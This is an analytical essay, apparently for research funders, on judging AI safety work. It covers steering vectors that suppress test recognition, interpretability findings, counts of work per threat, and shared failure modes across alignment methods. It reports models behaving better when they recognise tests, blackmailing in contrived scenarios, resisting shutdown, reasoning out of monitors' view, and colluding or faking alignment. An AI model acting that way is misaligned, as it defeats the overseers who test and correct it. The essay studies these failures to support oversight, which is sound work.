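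Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. The team built it from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting it during the tests made the model less able to recognise them, and the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them. The obvious alternative, making the tests more realistic, is hard to do cheaply because models can detect text that another language model wrote.

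The 8% isn't the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The tests were contrived, and the suppression was only partial. A bigger problem is that the vector itself may have carried some concept related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but considers it important to check. The model might also have been reacting to a scenario that seemed fictional, which isn't quite the same as recognising a test.

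Lindsey found several vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, yet did not lead to blackmail, one of the misbehaviours under study. An auditor could easily go wrong by trying many vectors and keeping the one that produced the most blackmail, because that selects for the result the audit is meant to measure. The auditor has to choose the vector by how well it suppresses recognition of the test, and only then measure the misbehaviour rate.

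A rise in misbehaviour also doesn't show by itself that the suppression worked. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it treated the exercise as a test of strategic ability. For such a model, successful suppression would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour.

What auditors need is a separate measure of whether the model still recognises the test. One candidate comes from Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The measure of success is again reconstruction:

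fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

The tools reach 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some contain false details, such as a king the text never mentions, but the general theme is usually right.

The researchers couldn't directly observe what the model believes, so they checked the tool on texts that should differ in how much they resemble a test. The tool's descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less often when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is decent evidence that the tool detects when the model recognizes a test, even if the model never says so. Further work is needed to show that the tool remains accurate while a steering vector is altering the activations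 it reads.

### Objections to judging work by proxy tasks

People can game proxy tasks, often without meaning to. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss any subtler lie. DeepMind's team acknowledges this problem and recommends that researchers regularly attack their own results, test on different data, and replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal.

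The hidden-goal exercise needed this kind of repair. In the original version, investigators received a set of training data that included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, so a good search could find the answer without any insight into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave AI agents their activation-describing tool to investigate the same model. These agents found the root cause more effectively than agents using the comparison methods, and could succeed without seeing the training data. The repaired task is closer to a real audit, in which nobody has planted clues, but it still uses a model that researchers deliberately made misaligned.

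There is also some direct evidence on optimising hard for safety benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would improve scores on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So a method found by optimising a proxy can work beyond that proxy. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that are already easy to measure, and contrasted them with problems such as scalable oversight, where flawed human judgement could let errors through. Their further checks were also tests, and a model able to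 recognise tests might pass them for the wrong reason.

Others object that understanding may prove useful later in ways no task would show. One reader of DeepMind's announcement asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before working them out, and considering only plans likely to succeed within ten years. The reader thought reasoning about impact steers researchers away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

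Google DeepMind replies that this might be true, and that its team members disagree about how much basic science to do. The team wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but expects that too many already do, because they enjoy it. Its compromise is for researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm the insight. If they can't find one after a genuine effort, they should probably move on.

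The evaluation-awareness result gives the objectors some support. It began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, the team spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent its assistant persona. They needed that direction before they had something to test, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful during the research.

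DeepMind answers that Lindsey's team had unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make. That seems fair, and it suggests that a funder could give a group with that record and access a longer period without a stated task, while asking a new group for one at the start. Examples like Newton's are little help in deciding how much undirected work to allow, because people remember the undirected work that succeeded. Medicine has a much longer record of spillovers from basic research.

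The deepest disagreement is over whether marginal fixes can add up to a solution. The reader who mentioned Newton complained that much of the field no longer even aspires to solve misalignment, and that everyone seemed to have given up. The complaint was mainly about other work, but the reader felt that pragmatic interpretability was a further step in the same direction. Others in the discussion answered that most progress is marginal, and that many small improvements could greatly reduce the risk without solving the problem. DeepMind's team concedes that it has, strictly speaking, given up on complete reverse-engineering, but says it hasn't given up on making AGI go well, and thinks partial understanding may be enough for that.

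Much of this depends on what dangerous systems will be like. Google DeepMind expects them to resemble current language models if they arrive soon, so techniques tested today have a reasonable chance of working on them. Someone who expects a very different kind of AI should be less enthusiastic about these techniques, though the same doubt applies to almost all experimental safety research. Even among similar systems, a fix might fail on one clever enough to notice the steering. A cell should therefore state which systems its claim covers. There is evidence for "reveals misbehaviour in current models that recognise tests" but almost none for "reveals misbehaviour in superintelligent models".

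### New evidence that networks are readable

DeepMind was pessimistic about reverse-engineering partly because of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons (its individual units) uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to separate those concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence for superposition.

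Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of those examined had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found just 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. According to Cammarata, a neuron that seems to detect an arbitrary mixture of things usually detects one concept that has broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

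Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and where the cutoff for weak activations is set. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), made the hypothesis easier to test by listing three ways it could fail: individual neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might respond to too many different things for a short description to cover, or descriptions might not predict when the neurons fire. The team then tested each possibility on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

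Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a few strong activations. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. Given a description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether that neuron would fire on a passage. This accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the comparison was with random text, and a passage about ships is easier to distinguish from random text than from a passage about ports.

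Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

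These findings make complete reverse-engineering look more plausible than it did in December 2025. They do less to address the other obstacles DeepMind listed, such as self-repair and the complexity of long reasoning with tools. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, returned to the field's original purpose, which included explaining unexpected behaviour and anticipating problems in models not yet built. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may not do so in the rare situations where a model does something dangerous, and most cells in the row concern those situations.

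In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) come closer to filling a cell because they tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A developer with good labels should therefore probably keep its trained classifier, but neurons could help when a new danger has no labelled examples yet.

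Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study unlearning, which developers might use to reduce misuse. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks instead of removing it. This interpretability work weakened the claim in the cell for unlearning, which is useful to anyone funding that method, but it did not itself reduce the threat.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards near-term work, despite the more encouraging findings about neurons. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey mainly stresses Anthropic's need to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to explain incidents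 such as its models' attacks on real computer systems, whereas DeepMind had stressed the slow progress of the older programme.

Models have also become harder to monitor from their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This affects the advice to try simple methods first. Investigators could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown just by reading its written reasoning, but they would learn less that way about a model that did most of its thinking without writing it down. Every cell that compares interpretability with reading the written reasoning will need new evidence as models change.

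### A form for a single project

A researcher could complete the following form in an afternoon and attach it to a grant proposal. The entries are for the evaluation-awareness work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The conditions and disconfirming results are suggestions based on the doubts about the 8% figure. One suggestion requires a model with a known fault, which researchers can now create by training an open model on invented documents.

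| Question | Entry for the evaluation-awareness case |
|---|---|
| What is the threat? | A misaligned model passes its safety tests, and its developer releases it |
| Which step does the method break? | The model recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would |
| What job does it do? | Detection; the steering applies only during tests and leaves the released model unchanged |
| What does it produce? | A steering vector, and a procedure for repeating the tests with the vector subtracted |
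| Who uses it? | The team auditing the model before release, and someone with the authority to delay the release |
| What is the future goal? | Stop more capable models from acting differently in tests |
| What is the proxy task? | Suppress recognition of tests in a current model whose behaviour depends on it |
| What must be true? | Researchers can isolate the model's recognition of tests; subtracting it does not create new motives; the test situations resemble real ones closely enough to matter |
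| What simpler methods should it beat? | More realistic tests, further training, and reading the model's written reasoning |
| What is the evidence so far? | Measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% |
| What would show that it does not work? | Equally strong vectors made from unrelated prompts raise misbehaviour just as much; a separate measure still finds that the model recognises the test; or a model trained to misbehave only outside tests continues to behave well under steering |
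| When does the claim need checking again? | With each new model, and whenever training changes how the model responds to tests |

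## Measuring how much work each threat receives

A completed form covers one project, so a funder has to add up many projects to find out which threats researchers are neglecting. Which threat appears to get the least attention can depend on whether the funder counts research agendas, staff, papers or something else.

### Thirteen counts from the Shallow Review

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is a good starting point because it connects research agendas to problems. It covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team at Arb Research collected more than 3,000 links, including the papers of about 120 safety researchers, preprints that mentioned terms such as "AI alignment", and posts from two discussion forums. The team used a language model for a first sort, then checked and reclassified the links by hand. The final version has about 800 links, up from about 300 a year earlier.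 The team asked ten colleagues to review the draft and 50 safety researchers to look over the parts they knew best.

An agenda could have several problems attached, or none. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website gives the totals for all 13 problems on davidad's list.

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training generalise wrongly | 29 |
| AI fools human supervisors | 26 |
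| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| AI hacks software supervisors | 13 |
| AI seeks resources and self-preservation | 8 |
| AI escapes from confinement | 8 |
| AI resists shutdown and modification | 6 |
| Rescue plans have to be fair | 4 |
| People cannot bargain as equals with a superintelligence | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
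| Rescue plans need dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Rescue plans are too complex for people to check | 0 |

The first three problems have 79 of the 128 links (about 62%), and the last six have 14 (about 11%). One likely reason is that researchers can study deception and wrongly generalised goals in today's models but cannot yet run experiments on bargaining with a superintelligence.

Another reason is that the popular problems are broad. Almost any research on training has some bearing on how goals generalise, so even agendas that would do little about this problem are linked to it. The counts also depend on how the list divides the problems. Six agendas are listed under resisting shutdown and eight under seeking resources, with four listed under both. If davidad had merged these two problems, the combined entry would have ten agendas and rank fifth.

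### What the links leave out

Each agenda counts once, whatever its size. The learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, is linked to three problems and has three full-time staff by the review's estimate. Pragmatic interpretability is linked to two problems and has 30 to 60 staff.

Some of the largest agendas have no links, so they add nothing to any of the 13 counts. One is adjusting models' behaviour through training, which the reviewers loosely estimate more than 500 people work on. Control and lie detection also have no links, although both clearly concern AI systems that might fool their supervisors. The count of 26 for that problem is therefore too low, even by the review's own descriptions of the agendas.

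Each link assumes that the agenda succeeds, so an agenda keeps its links even if it fails. Sparse coding, the family of techniques that includes sparse autoencoders, is linked to the three most popular problems. The review lists Google DeepMind's disappointing results with these tools among its critiques, but sparse coding still adds one to each problem's total.

Other low counts come from the review's scope. Besides misuse, the review leaves out policy, strategy, standards and legislation. These four are probably the main ways to stop someone else from deploying an unsafe superintelligence, so a count of three technical agendas is a poor measure of the total work on that problem.

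The data also has errors. A reader found that the entry for AE Studio, which looks for overlooked alignment ideas, gave invented titles for three pieces of work and cited a critique that didn't seem to exist. The links for the three works led to real research with different titles, and the entry has since been corrected to use them. The reader suspected that a language model had invented the titles and didn't know how many other entries had similar errors. One faulty entry matters little for a problem with 29 agendas, but AE Studio's is one of only three listed under deployment by someone else.

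### Counting staff and papers instead

The review gives staff estimates for most agendas, so a funder can reweight the counts. The simplest way is to add up the staff of every agenda linked to a problem. This counts some people several times, because one agenda can have up to five links. An alternative is to divide each agenda's staff equally among its problems:

staff for a problem = sum over its agendas of (agenda's staff ÷ number of problems linked to that agenda)

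For example, unlearning has 10 to 50 staff and links to three problems, so it contributes about 3 to 17 people to each. The table applies both methods to four problems and also shows how many papers and posts the review lists for their agendas.

| Problem | Agendas | Papers and posts | Staff, counted in full | Staff, divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes from confinement | 8 | 122 | 291–580+ | 131–218+ |
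| AI seeks resources and self-preservation | 8 | 63 | 29–85 | 10–32 |
| AI resists shutdown and modification | 6 | 54 | 13–45 | 3–16 |
| Someone else deploys first | 3 | 11 | 30–135 | 28–125 |

The staff figures for resisting shutdown leave out agent foundations, a branch of theory for which the review gives no estimate.

Escape and resource-seeking each have eight agendas. But when each agenda's staff are counted in full for every problem it addresses, the lowest staff estimate for escape is more than three times the highest for resource-seeking. Deployment by someone else ranks last by agendas and by papers but probably second by staff, especially when each agenda's staff are divided among its problems. A funder looking for the most neglected of these four problems would therefore choose deployment by someone else if counting agendas or papers, and resistance to shutdown if counting staff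 either way.

Some of these rankings are less certain than others. Many of the review's ranges span a factor of ten. Most of the uncertainty about deployment by someone else comes from one agenda, making openly released models harder to misuse, which has an estimated 10 to 100 people. When staff count in full, the range for deployment by someone else overlaps with the range for resource-seeking, so the order of those two could be reversed.

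The lead for escape is more secure but partly misleading. At least 200 of its 291 staff work on two agendas: attacking current models to find their weaknesses, and safeguards such as filters that block harmful requests. The review also labels agendas by how difficult they assume alignment will be. *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), an entry on the review's website, lists its target as the average case, as does the entry for attacks on models. The review's "worst-case" label covers situations such as AI systems commonly seeking power, which seems closer to a superintelligence plotting its escape. Without those two agendas, the estimate falls to between 91 and 380, which still exceeds the estimate for resource-seeking, but only slightly at the low end.

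Counting papers favours people who publish often. The review lists six outputs for safeguards, which have more than 100 staff, and ten for behaviour alignment theory, which has at most ten staff. Safeguards teams presumably spend much of their time building and running systems, while theorists can post an idea as soon as they have written it up. Within evaluations, the website's *Evals* (2025) page lists 57 papers on attacking models and three on whether AI agents can copy themselves. These lists are selective, and according to the review, a paper's omission is little evidence of how important it is.

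### Measures from outside the review

#### Counts of published papers

Larger collections of papers avoid some of this selection. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers published from 2020 to 2025, nearly all at machine learning and language processing conferences. Interpretability accounted for 34.9%, red-teaming for 19.3%, and alignment training for 18.2%, which together make up 72% of the papers.

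By this measure, interpretability is almost twice as large as alignment training. The Shallow Review's staff estimates differ, with roughly 380 to 930 people working on its interpretability agendas and more than 500 on alignment training. Companies have good reasons to employ people on alignment training even when the work doesn't lead to a paper, because the training makes their products usable. A funder that counted only papers might think alignment training needed more help than it does.

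*Whose Safety?* also reports that the catastrophic risks cited in public to justify the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed papers. This makes it hard to fill in a method-threat table from the literature, because the papers often don't show which catastrophe the researchers hope to prevent.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics, and words about catastrophic risk appeared almost exclusively in the safety papers. But a word can be distinctive without being common. They measured distinctiveness with a log-odds ratio, which in its simplest form is:

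log-odds ratio = logit(word's share of all words in ethics papers) − logit(word's share in safety papers)

A word that makes up 30 in every 10,000 words of the ethics papers and 3 in every 10,000 of the safety papers scores about 2.3, and so does a word that is a tenth as common in both. A few papers on catastrophe could therefore make that word a clear marker of safety research, even if such papers are a small part of the field. The collections also differ because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from the websites of safety labs and individual researchers, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears.

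Word counts are still useful for finding threats that only one field discusses. For example, the safety papers discussed AI agents colluding with one another and systems that repeatedly improve themselves, while the ethics papers discussed racial disparities, facial recognition, and people's inability to challenge automated decisions. To get closer to a count by threat, one of the researchers also assigned each paper up to three risk categories by hand, using only its title and abstract. A paper that explains its purpose only in its final section could therefore end up in the wrong category.

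Language models can now do this kind of sorting with little human effort, but their results need checking. The same researchers used one to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it integrated ideas from both. They compared 272 of its scores with their own using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. These changes may have corrected real mistakes, but they also mean that the second comparison is not independent of the model.

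A count based on safety categories can also miss threats outside them. *Brainrot* (2026) covers leading AI conferences, where safety papers rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. Much of that increase came from the growth of AI research as a whole, since safety's share rose only from 9% to 12%. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten concerned risks to thinking and mental health, such as addiction to AI systems or the loss of skills through relying on them. Neither risk is on davidad's list, so this gap doesn't appear in the 13 counts.

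#### What companies publish

Many of the people in the staff estimates work at AI companies. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 21 safety outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI, six for Meta and none for xAI. These counts depend on how much of its safety work each company publishes, as well as how much it does. Much of OpenAI's published safety work now appears in system cards, the long documents that accompany its models. A single card can report many tests, but a count of papers would treat it as one item or leave it out.

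The review estimates that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies it compared, so even if one company published much more than the others, safety could still be a small part of its work.

#### Expert judgement

These counts don't measure how much work a threat needs. Twenty-nine agendas may be too few for a severe threat, even if three are enough for a minor one. A funder has to estimate the need separately, usually from expert opinion.

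*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares how often US federal documents on AI cover each sector of the economy with experts' ratings of how vulnerable that sector is. Finance and healthcare were rated relatively vulnerable but received less coverage than sectors such as national security. The same comparison would work for research, with counts of research agendas or staff in place of documents. Experts should rate the danger of each threat before they see the counts, since a threat may otherwise seem more serious just because many researchers work on it.

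Consensus lists of research priorities are another form of expert opinion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes secure infrastructure for evaluations, meaning safe places to test dangerous models. The Shallow Review has no agenda for this and deliberately excludes highly secure data centres. Topics that experts recommend but a map of the field omits are good places to look for gaps. However, a consensus document doesn't show how many people already work on each topic, and experts are likely to favour problems they know. Surveys that also asked experts to rate problems outside their own specialty would help correct for this bias.

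### How to read an empty cell

An empty or nearly empty cell in a method-threat table may mean that the threat is neglected, that the problem is too hard for now, that the work belongs to another field, or that companies are doing it in private. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts open problems by why they remain open, because different kinds need different responses. Some remain open because researchers lack scientific or technical consensus, and others because safety practices at AI companies conflict with established ways of managing risk. A new experiment may not help with the second kind. A funder can rule out explanations for an empty cell one at a time, starting with the easiest to check.

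The easiest check is whether the measure would have counted the work if it existed. For example, the measure shows zero work on rescue plans too complex for people to check. Debate and guaranteed-safe AI, which proposes outputs with formal guarantees, would probably both help people check such plans. The reviewers gave debate two links and guaranteed-safe AI five, but none to this problem. The zero is therefore mostly a result of how they applied the labels, and would be a poor reason to start a new programme.

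If the measure isn't at fault, the next step is to search other fields, using their vocabulary. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics and 75% of ethics papers never refer to AI safety, so researchers in each field may not know the other's work. The search should also go beyond AI research. Psychologists and education researchers may well be studying how AI affects people's skills, so a count of ten papers at AI conferences isn't enough to tell whether that threat is neglected. The search should cover policy research in particular, because the count for deployment by someone else is low.

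Private work is harder to find. A large staff with few publications is one sign of it, as with safeguards. A funder can ask companies about their work, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and can look for evidence in system cards and job advertisements. Even if a company confirms that it is working on a threat, a funder may want to pay for public research, because rivals can't use unpublished results and outsiders can't check them.

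Past attempts are the best evidence of whether a problem is neglected or currently intractable. If several capable groups tried and stopped for the same technical reason, more money probably won't help until something changes. If few have tried, the funder can ask researchers with suitable skills to propose a first project and say what result would make them give up. If the problem is neglected, at least a few people who lack only money or time should be able to offer specific proposals. If nobody can suggest where to begin, the problem may need a small amount of exploratory theory before a larger programme makes sense.

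Resistance to shutdown looks more neglected than intractable by this test. The agendas linked to it are within the review's scope, and their researchers publish openly. They have proposed specific ways to build AI systems that accept being switched off, and the review lists a post describing serious flaws in one proposal, so people are still making and testing suggestions. The review's estimates total only 13 to 45 staff, excluding agent foundations, and most of these agendas also have other aims. Five more researchers would be a noticeable increase here but would barely change the total for safeguards. Much of the work is theoretical and could still prove very hard, so a funder might begin with two or three short grants and see whether the proposals survive criticism.

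## Finding conditions under which several methods fail together

A method-threat table can list many methods for a threat even when protection against it is poor. Suppose a funder worried about sabotage by AI agents supports a monitor for agents in use, a set of pre-release tests, and a team that investigates incidents. The three projects are in different rows of the table, but if they all rely on reading a model's written reasoning, a model that can plan without writing anything down could evade all three.

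### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several protections so that harm requires all of them to fail. A nuclear power station, for example, has reliable equipment, monitoring to detect faults, and emergency plans in case everything else fails. Accident researchers often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

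AI companies now describe their own safeguards in these terms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safeguards for three stages: isolated environments to contain models during research; alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model; and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

If protections fail independently, adding more of them greatly reduces the chance that they all fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is far lower than the 1% failure rate of a single, more reliable method. But if the ten methods always fail in the same circumstances, the probability is still 10%, the same as with only one of them.

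### A formula for shared failure

Most portfolios fall somewhere between those extremes, and a simple formula describes the middle ground. Suppose that n methods protect against a threat, and that with probability c some condition holds that defeats all of them. The rest of the time, which has probability 1 − c, each method fails independently with probability p, so all n fail with probability pⁿ. Adding the two cases gives:

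probability that every method fails = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

Engineers call the first term a common-cause failure. The table shows what happens when a funder starts with three methods that each fail 10% of the time, with a 2% chance of a condition under which they fail together.

| Portfolio | Probability that every method fails |
|---|---|
| Three methods, if there were no shared condition | 0.001 |
| Three methods with the shared condition | 0.021 |
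| The same three, each improved to fail only 5% of the time | 0.020 |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | 0.020 |
| The same three, plus a method that fails half the time but is immune to the condition | 0.0105 |
| The same three, after research that halves the chance of the condition | 0.011 |

The shared condition accounts for nearly all the risk, so improving the existing methods or adding another that is vulnerable to it barely reduces the risk. Adding the method that is immune to the condition halves the risk, even though that method fails half the time. In this example, an immune method that fails 95% of the time would still be a better addition than a fourth vulnerable method that fails 10% of the time.

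Nobody has a reliable estimate of c for any AI threat, but the comparison between grants is less sensitive to it than one might expect. If the shared condition had a probability of one in a thousand, the immune method that fails half the time would still be slightly better than the vulnerable one. At one in ten thousand, the immune method would be clearly worse, because it would have to fail less than about 18% of the time to be the better choice.

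The formula also holds only if the condition is certain to defeat every method. If it only raised each method's chance of failure to 30%, and the three still failed independently, the chance that all three fail would be about 0.0015 instead of 0.021. A funder therefore has to ask how much a condition raises each method's chance of failure, as well as which methods it affects.

### Seven methods and seven conditions

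Dung and Mai made the first dedicated attempt, as far as they know, to work out which alignment methods share weaknesses. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes are specific to one family of methods. For example, debate fails if people are easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths, but this doesn't affect methods without debaters. Dung and Mai looked for general failure modes, which could affect very different methods at once.

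Three of the seven methods train a model on feedback: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. The fourth is debate. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, as Anthropic did with its steering vector for test recognition. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, those AIs learn from the combined result, and the process repeats.

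#### How they judged each pair

Several methods could fail together if developers are unwilling or unable to accept the safety tax, the cost in money, time or performance of making a system safe. Dung and Mai judged that this would not cause RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation or representation engineering to fail. The first two already make products more useful, the third uses standard training techniques, and the fourth is cheap. They considered Scientist AI and amplification vulnerable, because a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future and amplification needs a person to split up every task. They left debate undecided because several rounds of argument before a human judge are expensive, but AI judges might take over most of the work.

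Several methods would also fail together if AI capabilities became extreme or advanced in sudden jumps. People can't give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own ability, and a jump could leave the current generation of AI too weak to supervise the next. Debate makes judging easier only up to a point, which Dung and Mai illustrate with a borrowed comparison to a gorilla trying to judge a debate between humans. They thought representation engineering would avoid this problem because it acts on the internal causes of behaviour, and that amplification would avoid it because a person controls which skills the AI learns.

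A model might also start pretending to share its developers' aims early in training. This could make any of the three feedback methods fail, as well as representation engineering, which researchers apply only after the model has acquired its abilities. Debate might expose the pretence, and a system without goals of its own would have no reason to pretend. Collusion between AI systems is a separate condition that threatens methods in which one AI judges, trains or argues against another, but not RLHF, where the feedback comes from people.

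The fifth condition is emergent misalignment. Researchers found that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code could make it behave badly in many unrelated areas. This happened to models that had already been through RLHF, and Dung and Mai expected it to happen with the other methods that keep the standard training process. Representation engineering might help, because the effect seems to come from internal features that the model learned earlier and that resemble "evil" characters.

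The last two conditions are that judging a task is not much easier than doing it, and that systems generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways. The first undermines methods that rely on feedback or a judge. The second affects every method except Scientist AI, whose safety is supposed to come from having no goals rather than from training in good behaviour.

In the table below, "fails" means that the condition is a failure mode for the method.

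| Method | High safety tax | Extreme or sudden capabilities | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Safe | Fails | Fails | Safe | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| RLAIF | Safe | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Safe | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
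| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Safe | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Safe | Safe | Fails | Safe | Safe | Safe | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Safe | Unclear | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Fails |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. A developer using all three would have something close to one layer of protection.

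#### What they recommend

Dung and Mai recommend work on Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which have few failure modes in their table apart from cost. They prefer Scientist AI because it doesn't need human annotations and has no obvious limit on its performance. Companies probably won't accept the cost for fear of falling behind, so Dung and Mai suggest publicly funded programmes, along with political action to make developers more willing to accept the extra cost of safety.

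They also want much more research on adding debate to the standard training process, with representation engineering as a further layer. These two methods share only one failure mode in the table, dangerous generalisation. Since that condition affects six of the seven methods, their third recommendation is to prioritise research on how alignment training generalises.

To count as layers, methods also have to work on the same system. The three feedback methods and representation engineering combine easily with current training. Debate and amplification depend on a model learning its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI needs new architectures and training methods. Dung and Mai point out that an incompatible method can still be worth keeping in reserve. If resistance to shutdown became a serious problem, for example, developers would benefit from having another training method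 ready.

### How far to trust the judgements

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the judgements are their own. They reached most of them by argument, because nobody has built a highly capable general system using debate, amplification or the full Scientist AI design. Some of the favourable entries also assume that the method works. For example, Dung and Mai count debate as safe from early deception because successful debate could uncover a deceptive model, but a funder needs to know whether debate would succeed against such a model.

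Dung and Mai's text is inconsistent with their table in several places. They write that amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it safe from both in the table. They call extreme capabilities a failure mode for Scientist AI, but list this as unclear in the table. In their discussion, they treat representation engineering as safe from dangerous generalisation, although they count this as a failure mode in both the table and their earlier analysis. The published version, Dung and Mai (2026), has the same table and inconsistencies.

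If the detailed text is right, amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which weakens the case for it, since representation engineering still has two and costs far less. The case for combining debate with representation engineering is unchanged, because the only failure mode they share is still dangerous generalisation. Scientist AI and representation engineering share no failure modes on either reading, so a funder might also want to know whether those two could work together.

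Counting shared failure modes can mislead because the modes may overlap and they differ in likelihood. Dung and Mai use the example of a model that behaves well in training but badly afterwards to illustrate both early deception and dangerous generalisation, and emergent misalignment is itself a form of generalisation. Two methods marked "fails" in all three columns may therefore share one weakness rather than three. One likely condition could also matter more than several unlikely ones.

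Dung and Mai considered only methods that try to make a system safe through training or design. They left out monitoring, evaluations and other measures that limit harm from a badly aligned system, and said that their differences from training and design methods make them promising additional layers. A funder needs to include these measures, because a developer is likely to use monitoring when it doubts that training has worked. A table that omits monitoring can't show whether monitoring and training fail together.

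### Whether good behaviour carries over

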